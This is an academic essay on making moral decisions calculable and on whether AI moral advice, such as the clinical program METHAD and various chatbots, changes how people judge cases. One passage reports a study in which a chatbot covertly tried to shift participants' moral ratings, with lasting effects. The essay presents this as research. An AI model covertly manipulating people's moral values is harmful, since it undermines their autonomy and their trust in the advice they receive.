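The sociologist Max Weber made rationalisation a central theme of his work but never explained it concisely. In *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, Kalberg (1980) finds four types of rationality in Weber's writings, of which the formal and the substantive matter most here. The dictionary entry *formal rationality* defines the formal type, in economic life, as the extent to which people can and do use impersonal, quantitative calculation. Substantive rationality concerns how well the result serves some ultimate value, such as equality or social justice. Weber called substantive rationality "full of ambiguities" (quoted in Elwell, *The Irrationality Factor (Part 1)*), and one could judge a result by an unlimited number of values.

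A hospital that stopped treatment whenever a program's score fell below 0.5 would be more rational in the formal sense than one where the outcome depended on who was on duty. It would be just as rational in that sense even if the program gave no weight to pain. Someone who praises an algorithm for making decisions rational may therefore mean only that it makes them calculable, while a critic who calls the same decisions irrational may be judging them by what happens to the patients.

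To make moral decisions calculable, someone has to specify the factors and put their weights on a common scale. In Weber's account of economic life, money is the best means of calculation. METHAD's score is used similarly on the ward, since it puts a refusal and a chance of recovery into the same units.

Factors and weights are enough to make advice consistent, but not enough to make it correct. In the earlier example of the woman who refuses an operation, a doctor who enters the same values will always get the same advice with a weight of −1.5, and will always get the opposite advice with a weight of −2.5. Choosing between the weights requires a standard of correctness, which METHAD's makers took from their training labels. The main objections to calculating moral decisions concern the common scale and this standard.

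### Values with no common measure

Isaiah Berlin, a value pluralist, thought that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) uses this to argue against the usual method in machine learning, which is to assign weights to values and optimise the sum. If Berlin is right, better weights would not help, because no weights are correct. A system that has to act could still weight the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time. The paper rejects asking a person partly because it doesn't scale. That matters less in a hospital, where an ethics committee may see only a few hard cases a month.

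*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) treats incommensurability as a failure of completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. This differs from not knowing enough, because the ward team could know everything about the man's pain and prognosis and still be unable to rank continuing against stopping.

Such options need not be equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one of them would settle the matter. But if a nurse found a slightly softer mattress, making continuing a little better, hardly anyone on the team would say that this settled the question. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par". In a passage quoted in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she says that they lie in the same neighbourhood of value but differ greatly in kind. A single score can't represent this. If continuing scored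 exactly 0.5 and the form recorded mattress comfort, the new mattress would decide the case.

A minority of philosophers think hard choices are hard only because people lack knowledge. On that view, the correct weights exist but are difficult to find.

Another reply is that people who decide consistently have already put their values on a scale, whatever they say about it. *Ethics2vec* (2025) assumes that any strategy an agent adopts is the best one by some weighted sum of the agent's criteria, so endorsing a strategy limits what the agent's weights can be. Suppose a hospital will give patients like the man on the ventilator four weeks of painful treatment for a 20% chance of survival, but not six weeks for the same chance. If it decides by a weighted sum, four weeks of pain must weigh no more than 20 percentage points of survival, and six weeks must weigh at least that much. One week therefore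 weighs between 3.3 and 5 points. The hospital could not then consistently refuse two weeks of treatment for a 12% chance, because two weeks weigh at most 10 points.

The calculation works only if the hospital adds the values together and counts each week of pain the same. Even then, it shows only the exchange rate the hospital has adopted, and Berlin could accept that while denying that the values themselves required this rate. Moral decisions can therefore be made calculable even if values are incommensurable, but the weights would be a policy someone had chosen, and a hospital that presented them as a measurement would be misleading its patients.

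Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest a use for METHAD that doesn't require people to agree on weights. In an ethical grey zone, the program could show that treatment should stop if certain factors carry weight and continue if others do, which would promote what they call "rational dissensus". In the earlier example, the chance of recovery counted 3 points in favour of continuing, and the man's pain and his likely wishes counted 2 points each against. A program could show that the team should continue if the pain and the wishes together deserve less than 3 points. The nurses and the daughter might still disagree, but they would know that they disagreed about how much weight those factors deserve.

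### The missing standard of correctness

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues set two criteria for good decisions in clinical ethics. A decision is accurate if it is the right one, meaning the one that best fits the relevant values and principles, given their weights in the case. It is transparent if patients receive reasons, stated in those terms, that both explain and justify it. They think hospitals should use AI in clinical ethics only if it does better on both criteria than doctors and committees already do. Their definition of accuracy assumes that there are right weights for the case, which Berlin would deny in at least some conflicts.

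Demaree-Cotton and colleagues doubt that METHAD could improve accuracy, and contrast it with programs that look for lung cancer. Developers train those programs on scans whose correct diagnosis is known from later evidence, including early scans in which radiologists had missed the cancer, so the programs can learn to detect cancers that radiologists miss. METHAD's training cases come only with human verdicts, so the researchers conclude that at best it could learn to match ethics committees.

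Their own discussion of pooling suggests that "at best" may be slightly too pessimistic. If three committees are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict is right about 78% of the time, so a program that reproduced it would do better than any one committee. But committees that learned from the same textbooks probably share many mistakes, and pooling would preserve those.

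It would also be hard to show that a program had surpassed the committees. When a program's reading of a scan differs from a radiologist's, a later biopsy can show that the program was right. METHAD's answers differed from its labels in about a quarter of new cases, and its makers had to count every difference as an error, including any where the program's answer was better.

A second doubt is that committees tend to reach settled verdicts on easy moral cases, and nobody knows whether the trade-offs that are right in those cases are also right in hard ones. Nearly everyone agrees that an unconscious adult should have painful emergency surgery that is very likely to save his life. It is much less clear whether doctors should give a child three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, which is how Demaree-Cotton and colleagues describe the case of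 the British baby Charlie Gard. The signs of lung cancer, by contrast, probably look similar in new patients.

They propose training a program on a very large number of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases. The program might then combine all the factors in a long case, which people struggle to do because they can keep only a few in mind at once. It would inform committees without replacing them. However, the proposal relies on the step from simple cases to difficult ones, which they had just questioned. It also assumes that people's reasons combine regularly enough for a program to learn the pattern.

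### Do people's reasons fit a weighted sum?

Keswani and colleagues studied how people combine their reasons. Their team includes Sinnott-Armstrong, so some of the doubts come from people who had themselves proposed modelling moral judgement. Between January and July 2024, they interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked them to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant chose between two patients three times. The descriptions listed the years of life each patient would gain, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

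The researchers built the first pair around two features that each participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. Everyone saw the same second and third pairs, which came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers. Participants split 14 to 6 on the second pair and 12 to 8 on the third.

Many participants said that assigning weights to features came closest to describing what they did, and a few openly gave the patients points. But they could say only that one feature mattered more than another, not by how much. Half of them also used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One participant thought having a dependant was important but saw no difference between one child and two, because losing a parent is terrible either way. A weighted sum has to add as much for the second child as for the first. A designer could solve this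 by recording only whether a patient has dependants. Others thought dependants mattered only if they were young, and a designer could add a condition for that too. But the designer would have to know each rule beforehand, and the rules differed from person to person.

Another participant, whose method is harder to accommodate, first compared the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and there are three patients: Ann would gain 20 years and has no dependants, Ben would gain 16 and has one, and Carla would gain 12 and has two. By this method, Ben should get the kidney before Ann, since their years are close and he has more dependants. Carla should get it before Ben for the same reason. But Ann should get it before Carla, because a difference of eight years is not close. No set of scores can reproduce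 these choices, since Ben would need a higher score than Ann, Carla a higher score than Ben, and Ann a higher score than Carla.

A program could make this participant's choices consistent only by changing at least one of them. The participant might welcome that after seeing that their choices were circular, but the program would no longer be showing their original reasons. Making a decision calculable can therefore conflict with showing the reasons behind it.

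Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature as they talked. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then decided during a comparison that they might indicate a patient's quality of life. A model trained only on survey answers might treat this change as noise, even though the participant had just thought of a reason for it. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said that more information could change their minds.

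These findings count against simple models more than against modelling in general. Keswani and colleagues say that one could argue for neural networks if accurate prediction were the only goal, but people can't easily interpret how they reach their answers. A model can therefore meet one of the two criteria that Demaree-Cotton and colleagues set without meeting the other. The simplest models have visible weights but may misrepresent how people reason. More flexible models may predict people's verdicts without revealing the reasons behind them.

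Twenty people making three choices each can't show how common any of these methods is, and transplant doctors may reason differently. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have been influenced by considerations they did not mention in the interviews.

### Showing reasons and inventing them

In a 1963 essay, later collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson used "rationalization" to mean an explanation that gives a person's own reason for acting. Such a reason combines something the person wants or values with a belief about the action. The doctor wants to spare the man pain and believes that stopping the ventilator will do so. But she could have this reason and stop the ventilator without acting for that reason. Davidson argued that it is her reason for acting only if it caused her to act. Many philosophers at the time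 denied that reasons could be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making the causal view dominant.

Davidson added that a reason explains an action only under a particular description. In his example, he flips a switch because he wants light, and also alerts a prowler outside. Wanting light is his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler. When the doctor switches off the ventilator, she ends the man's pain and follows the program's advice. If his daughter asks why, the honest answer depends on which of these the doctor was trying to do.

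Explaining a decision by the person's reasons, in this sense, requires no common scale or standard of correctness. The explanation can be accurate even if the decision was biased or foolish. Davidson thought that such an explanation justifies an action only in an "anaemic" way, by showing that the person saw something in its favour.

Rationalising a moral decision is easy, because the reasons need only fit a verdict already reached. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that most moral reasoning works this way. He describes a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, and they suggest emotional harm although the story rules it out. Many finally say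 they can't explain why it is wrong but just know it is. Haidt compares them to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

Haidt offered his theory only as a plausible alternative, and it describes how people judge rather than how they should. Some of his most striking examples involve taboos, which provoke stronger and quicker reactions than the slow decline of a patient on a ventilator. In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, Fine (2006) replied that reasoning can interrupt automatic judgements, and that some automatic judgements may themselves come from earlier moral thinking. A nurse's instant sense that treatment has gone on too long might result from many past discussions. Haidt's argument gives good grounds for suspicion about the reasons people state, but it doesn't show that all of them are invented.

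Invented reasons can also be useful. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, gives the example of an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then adopts the belief that heights are dangerous, that belief does not explain why it pulled back, but it is true and will help with later decisions. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". Rationalisation works because instincts, habits and social norms often contain information that people have never put into words, though he accepts that it sometimes fails.

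His defence might apply to the nurse who invents a reason for her feeling about the ventilator, since experience has shaped that feeling. It applies less well to a doctor who follows a score of 0.36 and then invents reasons for doing so. Anything she learns from those reasons comes from the program's training labels, so it is useful to her only if the program's verdicts are good.

Programs can produce invented reasons too. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) discusses "AI rationalization", which is modelled on the plausible explanations people give when they can't report how they decided. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) says that critics have called after-the-fact explanations for medical AI "fool's gold", but it disagrees with those critics.

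*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) recommends explanations that help users give "solid, coherent, and reasonable justifications" for their decisions. Someone could meet that standard with reasons that had influenced neither the user nor the program, so such advice can blur the difference between showing the reasons behind a decision and inventing reasons for it.

### Whose reasons does the committee give?

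Demaree-Cotton and colleagues are more hopeful about transparency than about accuracy. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing what produced them or how much each factor contributed. The researchers think that requiring clinicians to say where their weights differ from the program's could help them communicate the actual reasons for a decision, even when they reject the recommendation.

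The exercise would give the committee something specific to say, but it might not reveal the actual reasons. On the rough points used earlier, the ventilator case comes to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which favours stopping. A committee that wants to continue could explain the difference by raising the chance of recovery to 4.5, lowering the pain to 0.5, or lowering the man's likely wishes to 0.5. All three explanations fit its verdict equally well. If, as the argument first assumed, its members can't tell by introspection how much weight they gave each factor, they may choose whichever explanation sounds best.

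*AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2020) proposes using the repeated choices in the kidney method to compare the features people say should matter with the features that affect their choices. If people say that religion should not count but their choices depend on it, the researchers can tell them so, or remove religion from the model. A committee could learn from this what usually influences its decisions. However, the results would come from hypothetical cases and would not prove what influenced the committee in a particular case.

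Now suppose the committee agrees with the program. The screen shows 0.36 with two reasons, that the treatment is painful and that the man would probably have refused it. The committee votes to stop and copies both reasons into its record. To find out whether they were the committee's own reasons, we could ask whether it would have decided differently without one of them, for instance if the pain had been easy to control.

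To test whether the committee cared about the pain itself, one can leave 0.36 on the screen and tell the members that the pain is now under control. If they change their vote, the pain probably mattered to them directly. If they still vote to stop, it may have mattered only in the program's calculation. Changing the entry for pain and running the program again is a weaker test. The score might rise to 0.55 and the committee might vote to continue, but a committee that simply obeyed the score would do the same.

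Even this test can miss a reason that moved the committee. If the chance of recovery is worth only 1 point, the total is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. Removing either the pain or the man's likely wishes raises it to −1, so a committee that had carefully weighed both would still stop. Its decision would change only if both were removed, which would raise the total to +1. The test therefore has to cover combinations of reasons as well as single ones. The members would also be answering a hypothetical question about themselves, and Haidt's work suggests that they might invent the answer. It would help if each member wrote down an answer before hearing the others.

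If only the score affected the committee's decision, the explanation in the record is invented, even if the two reasons it gives for stopping are good ones. The members might come to accept those reasons and use them to decide the next case, as the infant in Cushman's example adopts a belief about heights. The record of this case would still be wrong, and the committee could correct it by writing that it had followed the program's advice.

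## Whether machine advice changes people's moral judgements

Suppose the doctor plans to keep the ventilator on, reads a program's advice to stop, and changes her mind. If she was only considering the advice, as the first position assumes, something should justify the change. The advice may have contained a good reason she had missed, or she may have known that the program had a good record and taken its verdict as evidence that she was wrong. If people use advice in these ways, experiments should find that they change their minds more when it includes good reasons or comes from a reliable adviser. If neither makes a difference, people are probably not considering the advice in either way.

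### Everyday dilemmas, with and without reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with people in Britain that tested both predictions. Landes had earlier co-written the argument for inspiration machines. The experiments used everyday dilemmas that someone might take to a chatbot. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

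In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written. Some participants believed that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. The supposed source made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. Nobody answered without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the selfish advice, the generous advice or both had an effect.

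The second experiment tested whether the adviser's record mattered. Its 490 participants judged a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, then read its advice on the same dilemma and judged it again. For about half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, for example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the good version's at 38.

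Both groups then read the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma. Selfish and generous advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart among those who had used the good version of the chatbot, and about 29 points apart among those who had used the useless one. This difference could easily be chance, so a poor record did not detectably reduce the chatbot's influence. However, the useless version's rating rose to about zero after the final advice, so some participants may have decided that it had improved. The effect is probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose two dilemmas on which the advice had worked in the first experiment.

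In the third experiment, all 663 participants read advice to take the selfish option, but the reasons given for it varied. One group got good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another got a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length of the other advice. A third group got absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the sale.

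The recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish. With good reasons, the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points, not significantly larger than the shift without reasons. Absurd reasons made answers 7 points more generous, so people were at least reading the text. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation when it "seems good enough", but stop when they see an obvious warning sign.

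Deference is only one possible explanation. Anyone who reads the laptop dilemma already knows that $300 is more than $200. A bare recommendation to take the money may work like Rahij pointing at the window, by making people look again at a reason they already had. Spelling that reason out would then add little. The experiment would have been a harder test if participants had been unlikely to think of the good reasons themselves. It could also have missed a small benefit from reasons, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the final answers, or nearly 9 points.

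Participants who read the good reasons agreed more strongly that the chatbot's reasons had made them rethink. But their answers show little sign of rethinking, and people's reports about their own thinking are unreliable, so it is hard to know how much they did.

### A staged AI and a human majority

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons made a large difference. Their experiment at a Moscow laboratory adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people go along with a group's unanimous answers even when they might otherwise reject them. The 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save five.

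A control group judged the dilemmas alone. A second group heard brief answers from what they believed was an AI, and a third heard the AI's answers with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The AI was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which an assistant played. A fourth group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. In 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers chose answers that most people would reject.

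The researchers measured how far participants' ratings, on a five-point scale, were from a set of reference answers, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority, played by six actors. By that measure, adding reasons increased conformity by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, and made the AI about as influential as the actors.

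However, the paper also says that the reference answers came from the control group. If so, a smaller distance would mean that participants had kept to the usual view and resisted the advice. The paper is inconsistent about whether the scripted answers favoured moral rules or saving more lives. For these reasons, and because each group had about 41 people, the result deserves less weight than the British one.

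If the researchers' reading is correct, the two studies may still be compatible. People might accept an unexplained recommendation to sell a laptop for more money because nothing about it seems wrong. They have reason to be suspicious of a machine that repeatedly contradicts what nearly everyone thinks about killing, and an explanation might reduce that suspicion. One participant who was given only answers, without explanations, guessed that the AI "has not been fully trained yet".

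The interviews also suggest that reasons can persuade people in different ways. One participant had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that all the people involved had been in the same position. That participant had apparently considered a reason. Another said that the AI had the "fundamental postulates" built into it, and agreed that it knew more about morality. For this participant, the AI's reasoning seems to have made the AI more impressive without making the case clearer. An index of conformity would count both participants the same.

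Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed greatly from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI give reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that people who heard the AI's reasons had updated their judgements rather than just going along with it. The forms suggest that these people meant what they said, but someone who sincerely defers to a machine would also write the same verdict she gave aloud.

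### Earlier experiments

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave participants feedback about their own values, supposedly from an AI, before they chose which patient should get a kidney. The feedback was random, yet the researchers found some evidence that it influenced people's choices. This suggests that feedback attributed to an AI can affect moral choices without recommending anything, but it doesn't show whether people follow recommendations.

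Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested the effect of recommendations in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). In December 2022 they had asked ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes advised for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Participants read one of these answers before judging whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Of those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice, 63% thought pushing him was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it. According to Venerina and colleagues, participants also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

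The same researchers then tested advice without arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 1,269 Americans read advice about the bridge case from ChatGPT or from an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows the share of each group that thought pushing the stranger was right.

| Source and direction of the advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
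|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for the sacrifice | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against it | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, for the sacrifice | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor, against it | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, while neither the argument nor the source made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant and accept any advice that gets them out of it. People who followed advice attributed to ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than people who followed the same advice attributed to the moral advisor. The researchers take this as a sign that people first adopted the advice and then found it convincing.

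The percentages probably overstate what would happen on a ward. The analysis included only people who correctly identified the adviser and the advice, which may have removed many who had paid it little attention. There was also no group without advice, but since most people normally say that pushing the stranger is wrong, the advice in favour probably had most of the effect. The bridge case is also so strange that participants may have had no settled view to give up.

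ChatGPT no longer recommended either option in this dilemma by the time the researchers wrote up the follow-up, but newer models are inconsistent in other ways. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' moral verdicts were fairly robust to superficial changes in a story but highly sensitive to changes in point of view. If that holds for hospital cases, a nurse and a daughter who each describe the man on the ventilator could get different advice, and each might follow it.

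Advice can also change what people do without changing what they think is right. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a one was worth 50 pence and a six £3, though the researchers paid only one participant in ten for the roll. Some participants first read advice to be honest or to report a high number, written either by other people or by the language model GPT-J. A comparison group read no advice.

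Advice to lie increased lying, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty. The source of the advice made no difference, even when participants knew it. If people had been deferring to the advice, the advice to be honest should also have worked, at least on participants who would otherwise have lied. The difference suggests that some people used the advice to lie as an excuse. A doctor who wants an exhausting case to end could use the program's 0.36 in the same way, without believing that the program knows better than she does.

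### Whether the changes last

If people adopt a verdict only to escape a dilemma, they might abandon it soon afterwards. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from moral rules (deontology) and the other from overall consequences (utilitarianism). In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

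The researchers scored people's inclinations with process dissociation, which uses ten dilemmas in which a harmful act produces the better overall outcome and ten in which it does not. Suppose someone rejects the act in nine of the ten dilemmas where it does not produce the better outcome, but in only four of the ten where it does. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which reflects how much outcomes affect her answers. Her deontological score is 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which estimates how often she rejects harm when outcomes don't decide her answer.

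Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had deontological scores 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group's. Two weeks later, the gap was 0.53. The other group had higher utilitarian scores, by 0.98 standard deviations at first and 0.73 two weeks later. In a second study, of 274 Americans, each chatbot raised the score it was meant to raise, by 0.77 and 0.67 standard deviations compared with a group that used no chatbot.

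Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as evidence that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who remembered finally deciding against smothering the baby in one dilemma could give the same answer again without remembering the reason for it, or without ever having understood it.

The second study came closer to testing understanding by asking about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The rise in deontological scores went with lower support for nearly all of them, including compulsory organ donation, legal prostitution, gun restrictions and quarantine. The researchers had predicted this, because people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing may prefer not to approve any change. This pattern looks more like general caution than an understanding of why a particular harm is wrong. The analysis also relies on a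 correlation between people's scores and their policy views, which could have other causes. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on support for any of the policies.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot could covertly change people's moral judgements and that the changes lasted. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings, and others with a neutral one. On a nine-point scale, attempts to make people stricter raised the average rating from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 about two weeks later. Attempts to make them more lenient lowered it from about 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of the acts discussed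 with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

The chatbot tried to lower ratings above five and raise those below five. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people rate something again. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation. The flat average in the neutral condition is weaker evidence against this drift than it seems, because it started at about 5.4 and upward and downward drift could have cancelled out.

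Even if these effects are real, a lasting change doesn't necessarily mean that people learned something. The same chatbot made people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending only on their initial judgements. It might have given good reasons in both directions, but people who had simply adopted its attitude could show the same change two weeks later.

### Distrust and resistance

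People often say they don't trust machines on moral questions. Myers and Everett (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, 2025) found that participants trusted human advisers more than artificial ones even when the advice was identical. Such distrust could protect people from bad advice if they acted on it, but in the laptop experiments participants rated the AI as less reliable than the philosopher and still followed both equally.

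*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) also found that general trust in AI did not predict whether people changed their moral judgements. The researchers showed 130 younger and older adults in Japan a ChatGPT argument against whatever judgement they had just made. About a third reversed their judgement in each of two trolley dilemmas, and people who had been less confident in their first answer were more likely to do so. The study had no group that judged twice without a counterargument, so some of these less confident participants might have changed their minds anyway.

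On this evidence, a hospital shouldn't assume that sceptical staff will be hard to influence. A doctor who sincerely distrusts the program can still find its figure of 0.36 persuasive when she doesn't know what to do.

Evidence from real decisions is more favourable to the first position. In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed a randomised experiment on a risk assessment for people awaiting trial. Judges deciding whether to release someone received the assessment in only some cases, and it made little overall difference to their decisions.

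The judges were experienced professionals making decisions about a real person's liberty, while the participants in most of the other studies answered questions about imaginary people. But the assessment mainly gave predictions about the accused, so the trial doesn't show that judges would resist a moral verdict. A small overall effect could hide changes in individual cases. If the scores made judges stricter with ten people in a hundred and more lenient with another ten, the proportion released would stay the same. Judges might also have followed the assessment whenever it agreed with what they would have done without it.

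### Telling learning from deference

If the doctor changes her verdict from continuing to stopping, she may have seen a reason, deferred to the program, reconsidered the case or found an excuse. Researchers can't tell which from the verdict alone. They also can't conclude from an unchanged verdict that the advice had no effect, since she might have learned something about the man's pain and still thought that the promise to his daughter mattered more. They therefore have to change something else and see whether her verdict changes too.

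| Test | If she learned a reason | If she deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her that the program chose its verdict at random | She keeps her new verdict | She goes back to her old one |
| Give her a different-looking case to which the reason applies | She applies it without help | She has no help from the earlier verdict |
| Give her a similar-looking case to which the reason does not apply | She sees the difference | She may repeat the earlier verdict |

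Telling people that a verdict was random is an easy test to run, but it can mislead. A doctor who deferred to the program may since have invented reasons for stopping, and she could keep her verdict for those reasons even after she learns that the program was worthless. The new cases are harder to pass by accident, and they also test for moral understanding in Hills's sense.

Suppose researchers show the ventilator case to three randomly assigned groups of doctors. One group gets no advice, another gets only a recommendation to stop, and the third gets the same recommendation with the reason that nobody can control the man's pain. If 40% of the first group would stop, compared with 60% of each of the others, the verdicts alone show no effect from adding the reason.

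A week later, all the doctors judge two more patients without the program. One is a woman whose case is much like that of the man on the ventilator, except that a simple drug controls her pain. The other is a young man with a different illness whose pain nobody can control. If the doctors who had learned the reason are more likely than the group without advice to stop treatment for the young man, but no more likely to stop it for the woman, they have probably learned something about pain. If they are more likely to stop it for the woman too, they may have learned only that the program favours stopping.

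The researchers would need the bare-recommendation group for comparison, because those doctors might have thought of the pain themselves once the program prompted them to look again. If they did as well on the new patients as the doctors who had read the reason, that would support the idea that a recommendation can work by directing attention. The researchers would also need to vary the program's track record, as Landes and colleagues did, to find out whether doctors who defer do so more readily to a reliable program.

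## Whether machine advice changes how people weigh a case

Advice can change a deliberation without changing its verdict. Suppose the ward team would have stopped the ventilator without advice, mainly because of the man's pain. A program then predicts that he has a 15% chance of leaving hospital alive. The team still stops the ventilator, but it spends the meeting discussing the prediction and hardly mentions his pain. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would find no effect. To detect one, researchers have to find out how much each consideration counted, how hard people thought, or what they can do later without the program.

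### Risk scores and the weight of risk

According to the first position, a prediction should correct a person's estimate of a fact without changing how they weigh that fact against other considerations. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, with 2,140 Americans who had no special expertise. Some decided whether to detain defendants before trial, balancing the defendants' liberty against the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date. Others decided whether the government should give people home improvement loans, balancing the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. Half the participants also saw a program's estimate of the risk, given as a percentage without a recommendation.

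If the percentage changes people's decisions, it may do so by changing what they believe about the risk or how much they care about it. An earlier study of 340 judges could not separate the two, because it recorded only their sentences. Asking the judges to estimate the risk would not have helped, because the question would have drawn their attention to it. Green and Chen therefore had a quarter of their participants estimate risks while the rest made decisions about the same people. They used the average estimate as a stand-in for what the deciders believed, calculating it separately for participants who had and had not seen the program's figure. They could then compare how deciders with and without the figure treated people whose estimated risk was the same.

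In the loans task, the program's figures lowered participants' average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. If they had weighed risk as before, they should have approved more loans, with the rejection rate falling from 22% to about 15% in Green and Chen's simulations. Instead it stayed almost the same, at 22.1% without the figures and 23.1% with them. Participants thought the applicants were safer but were less willing to accept a given level of risk. At an estimated risk of 30%, they rejected 8.7% of applicants without the figures and 18.8% with them.

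In the detention task, each rise of 10 percentage points in estimated risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 when participants did not see the risk estimates and by 2.39 when they did. Participants who saw the estimates were more lenient with low-risk defendants and harsher with high-risk ones. In the simulations, this change in weighing lowered the overall detention rate but widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points.

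Participants don't seem to have noticed any of this. Those who had seen the program's figures expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. Giving risk more weight might still be an improvement if people had been neglecting it. Green and Chen object that it would amount to a change in public policy that nobody had debated.

### Predictions about kidney patients

*How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?* (2022) describes a similar effect in choices between two patients who need the same kidney. One group of online workers saw whether each patient had once donated a kidney, how long they had waited, and how advanced their disease was. A second group also saw each patient's predicted chance of being alive five years after the transplant.

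Pairs of patients with the same predicted chance of survival are the most informative, because the prediction gives no reason to prefer either patient. Suppose 70% of people who see no prediction choose a patient who has waited longer over one who is sicker, but only 60% do so when shown that both have an 85% chance of survival. Showing the prediction would then have changed how people weigh waiting time against sickness. The researchers expected no change in such pairs, but they found one.

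In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the predictions came from an AI and others that they came from a doctor. Predictions attributed to the AI influenced people's choices more and did more to reduce the influence of the other three facts. The researchers suggest that people may treat an AI's prediction as a summary of those facts.

That would be partly sensible. If a survival prediction already reflects how advanced the disease is, using the stage of disease as further evidence about survival would count it twice. But the experiment included the stage of disease because many people think that the sickest patients deserve priority, and it included waiting time because of a principle of equal treatment. A survival prediction doesn't account for either of these reasons. Someone who discounts five years of waiting because the screen shows an 85% chance of survival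 is treating a medical summary as if it also covered the moral reasons. Someone on the ward could disregard the promise to the man's daughter because of a prognosis in the same way.

### What choices reveal about weights

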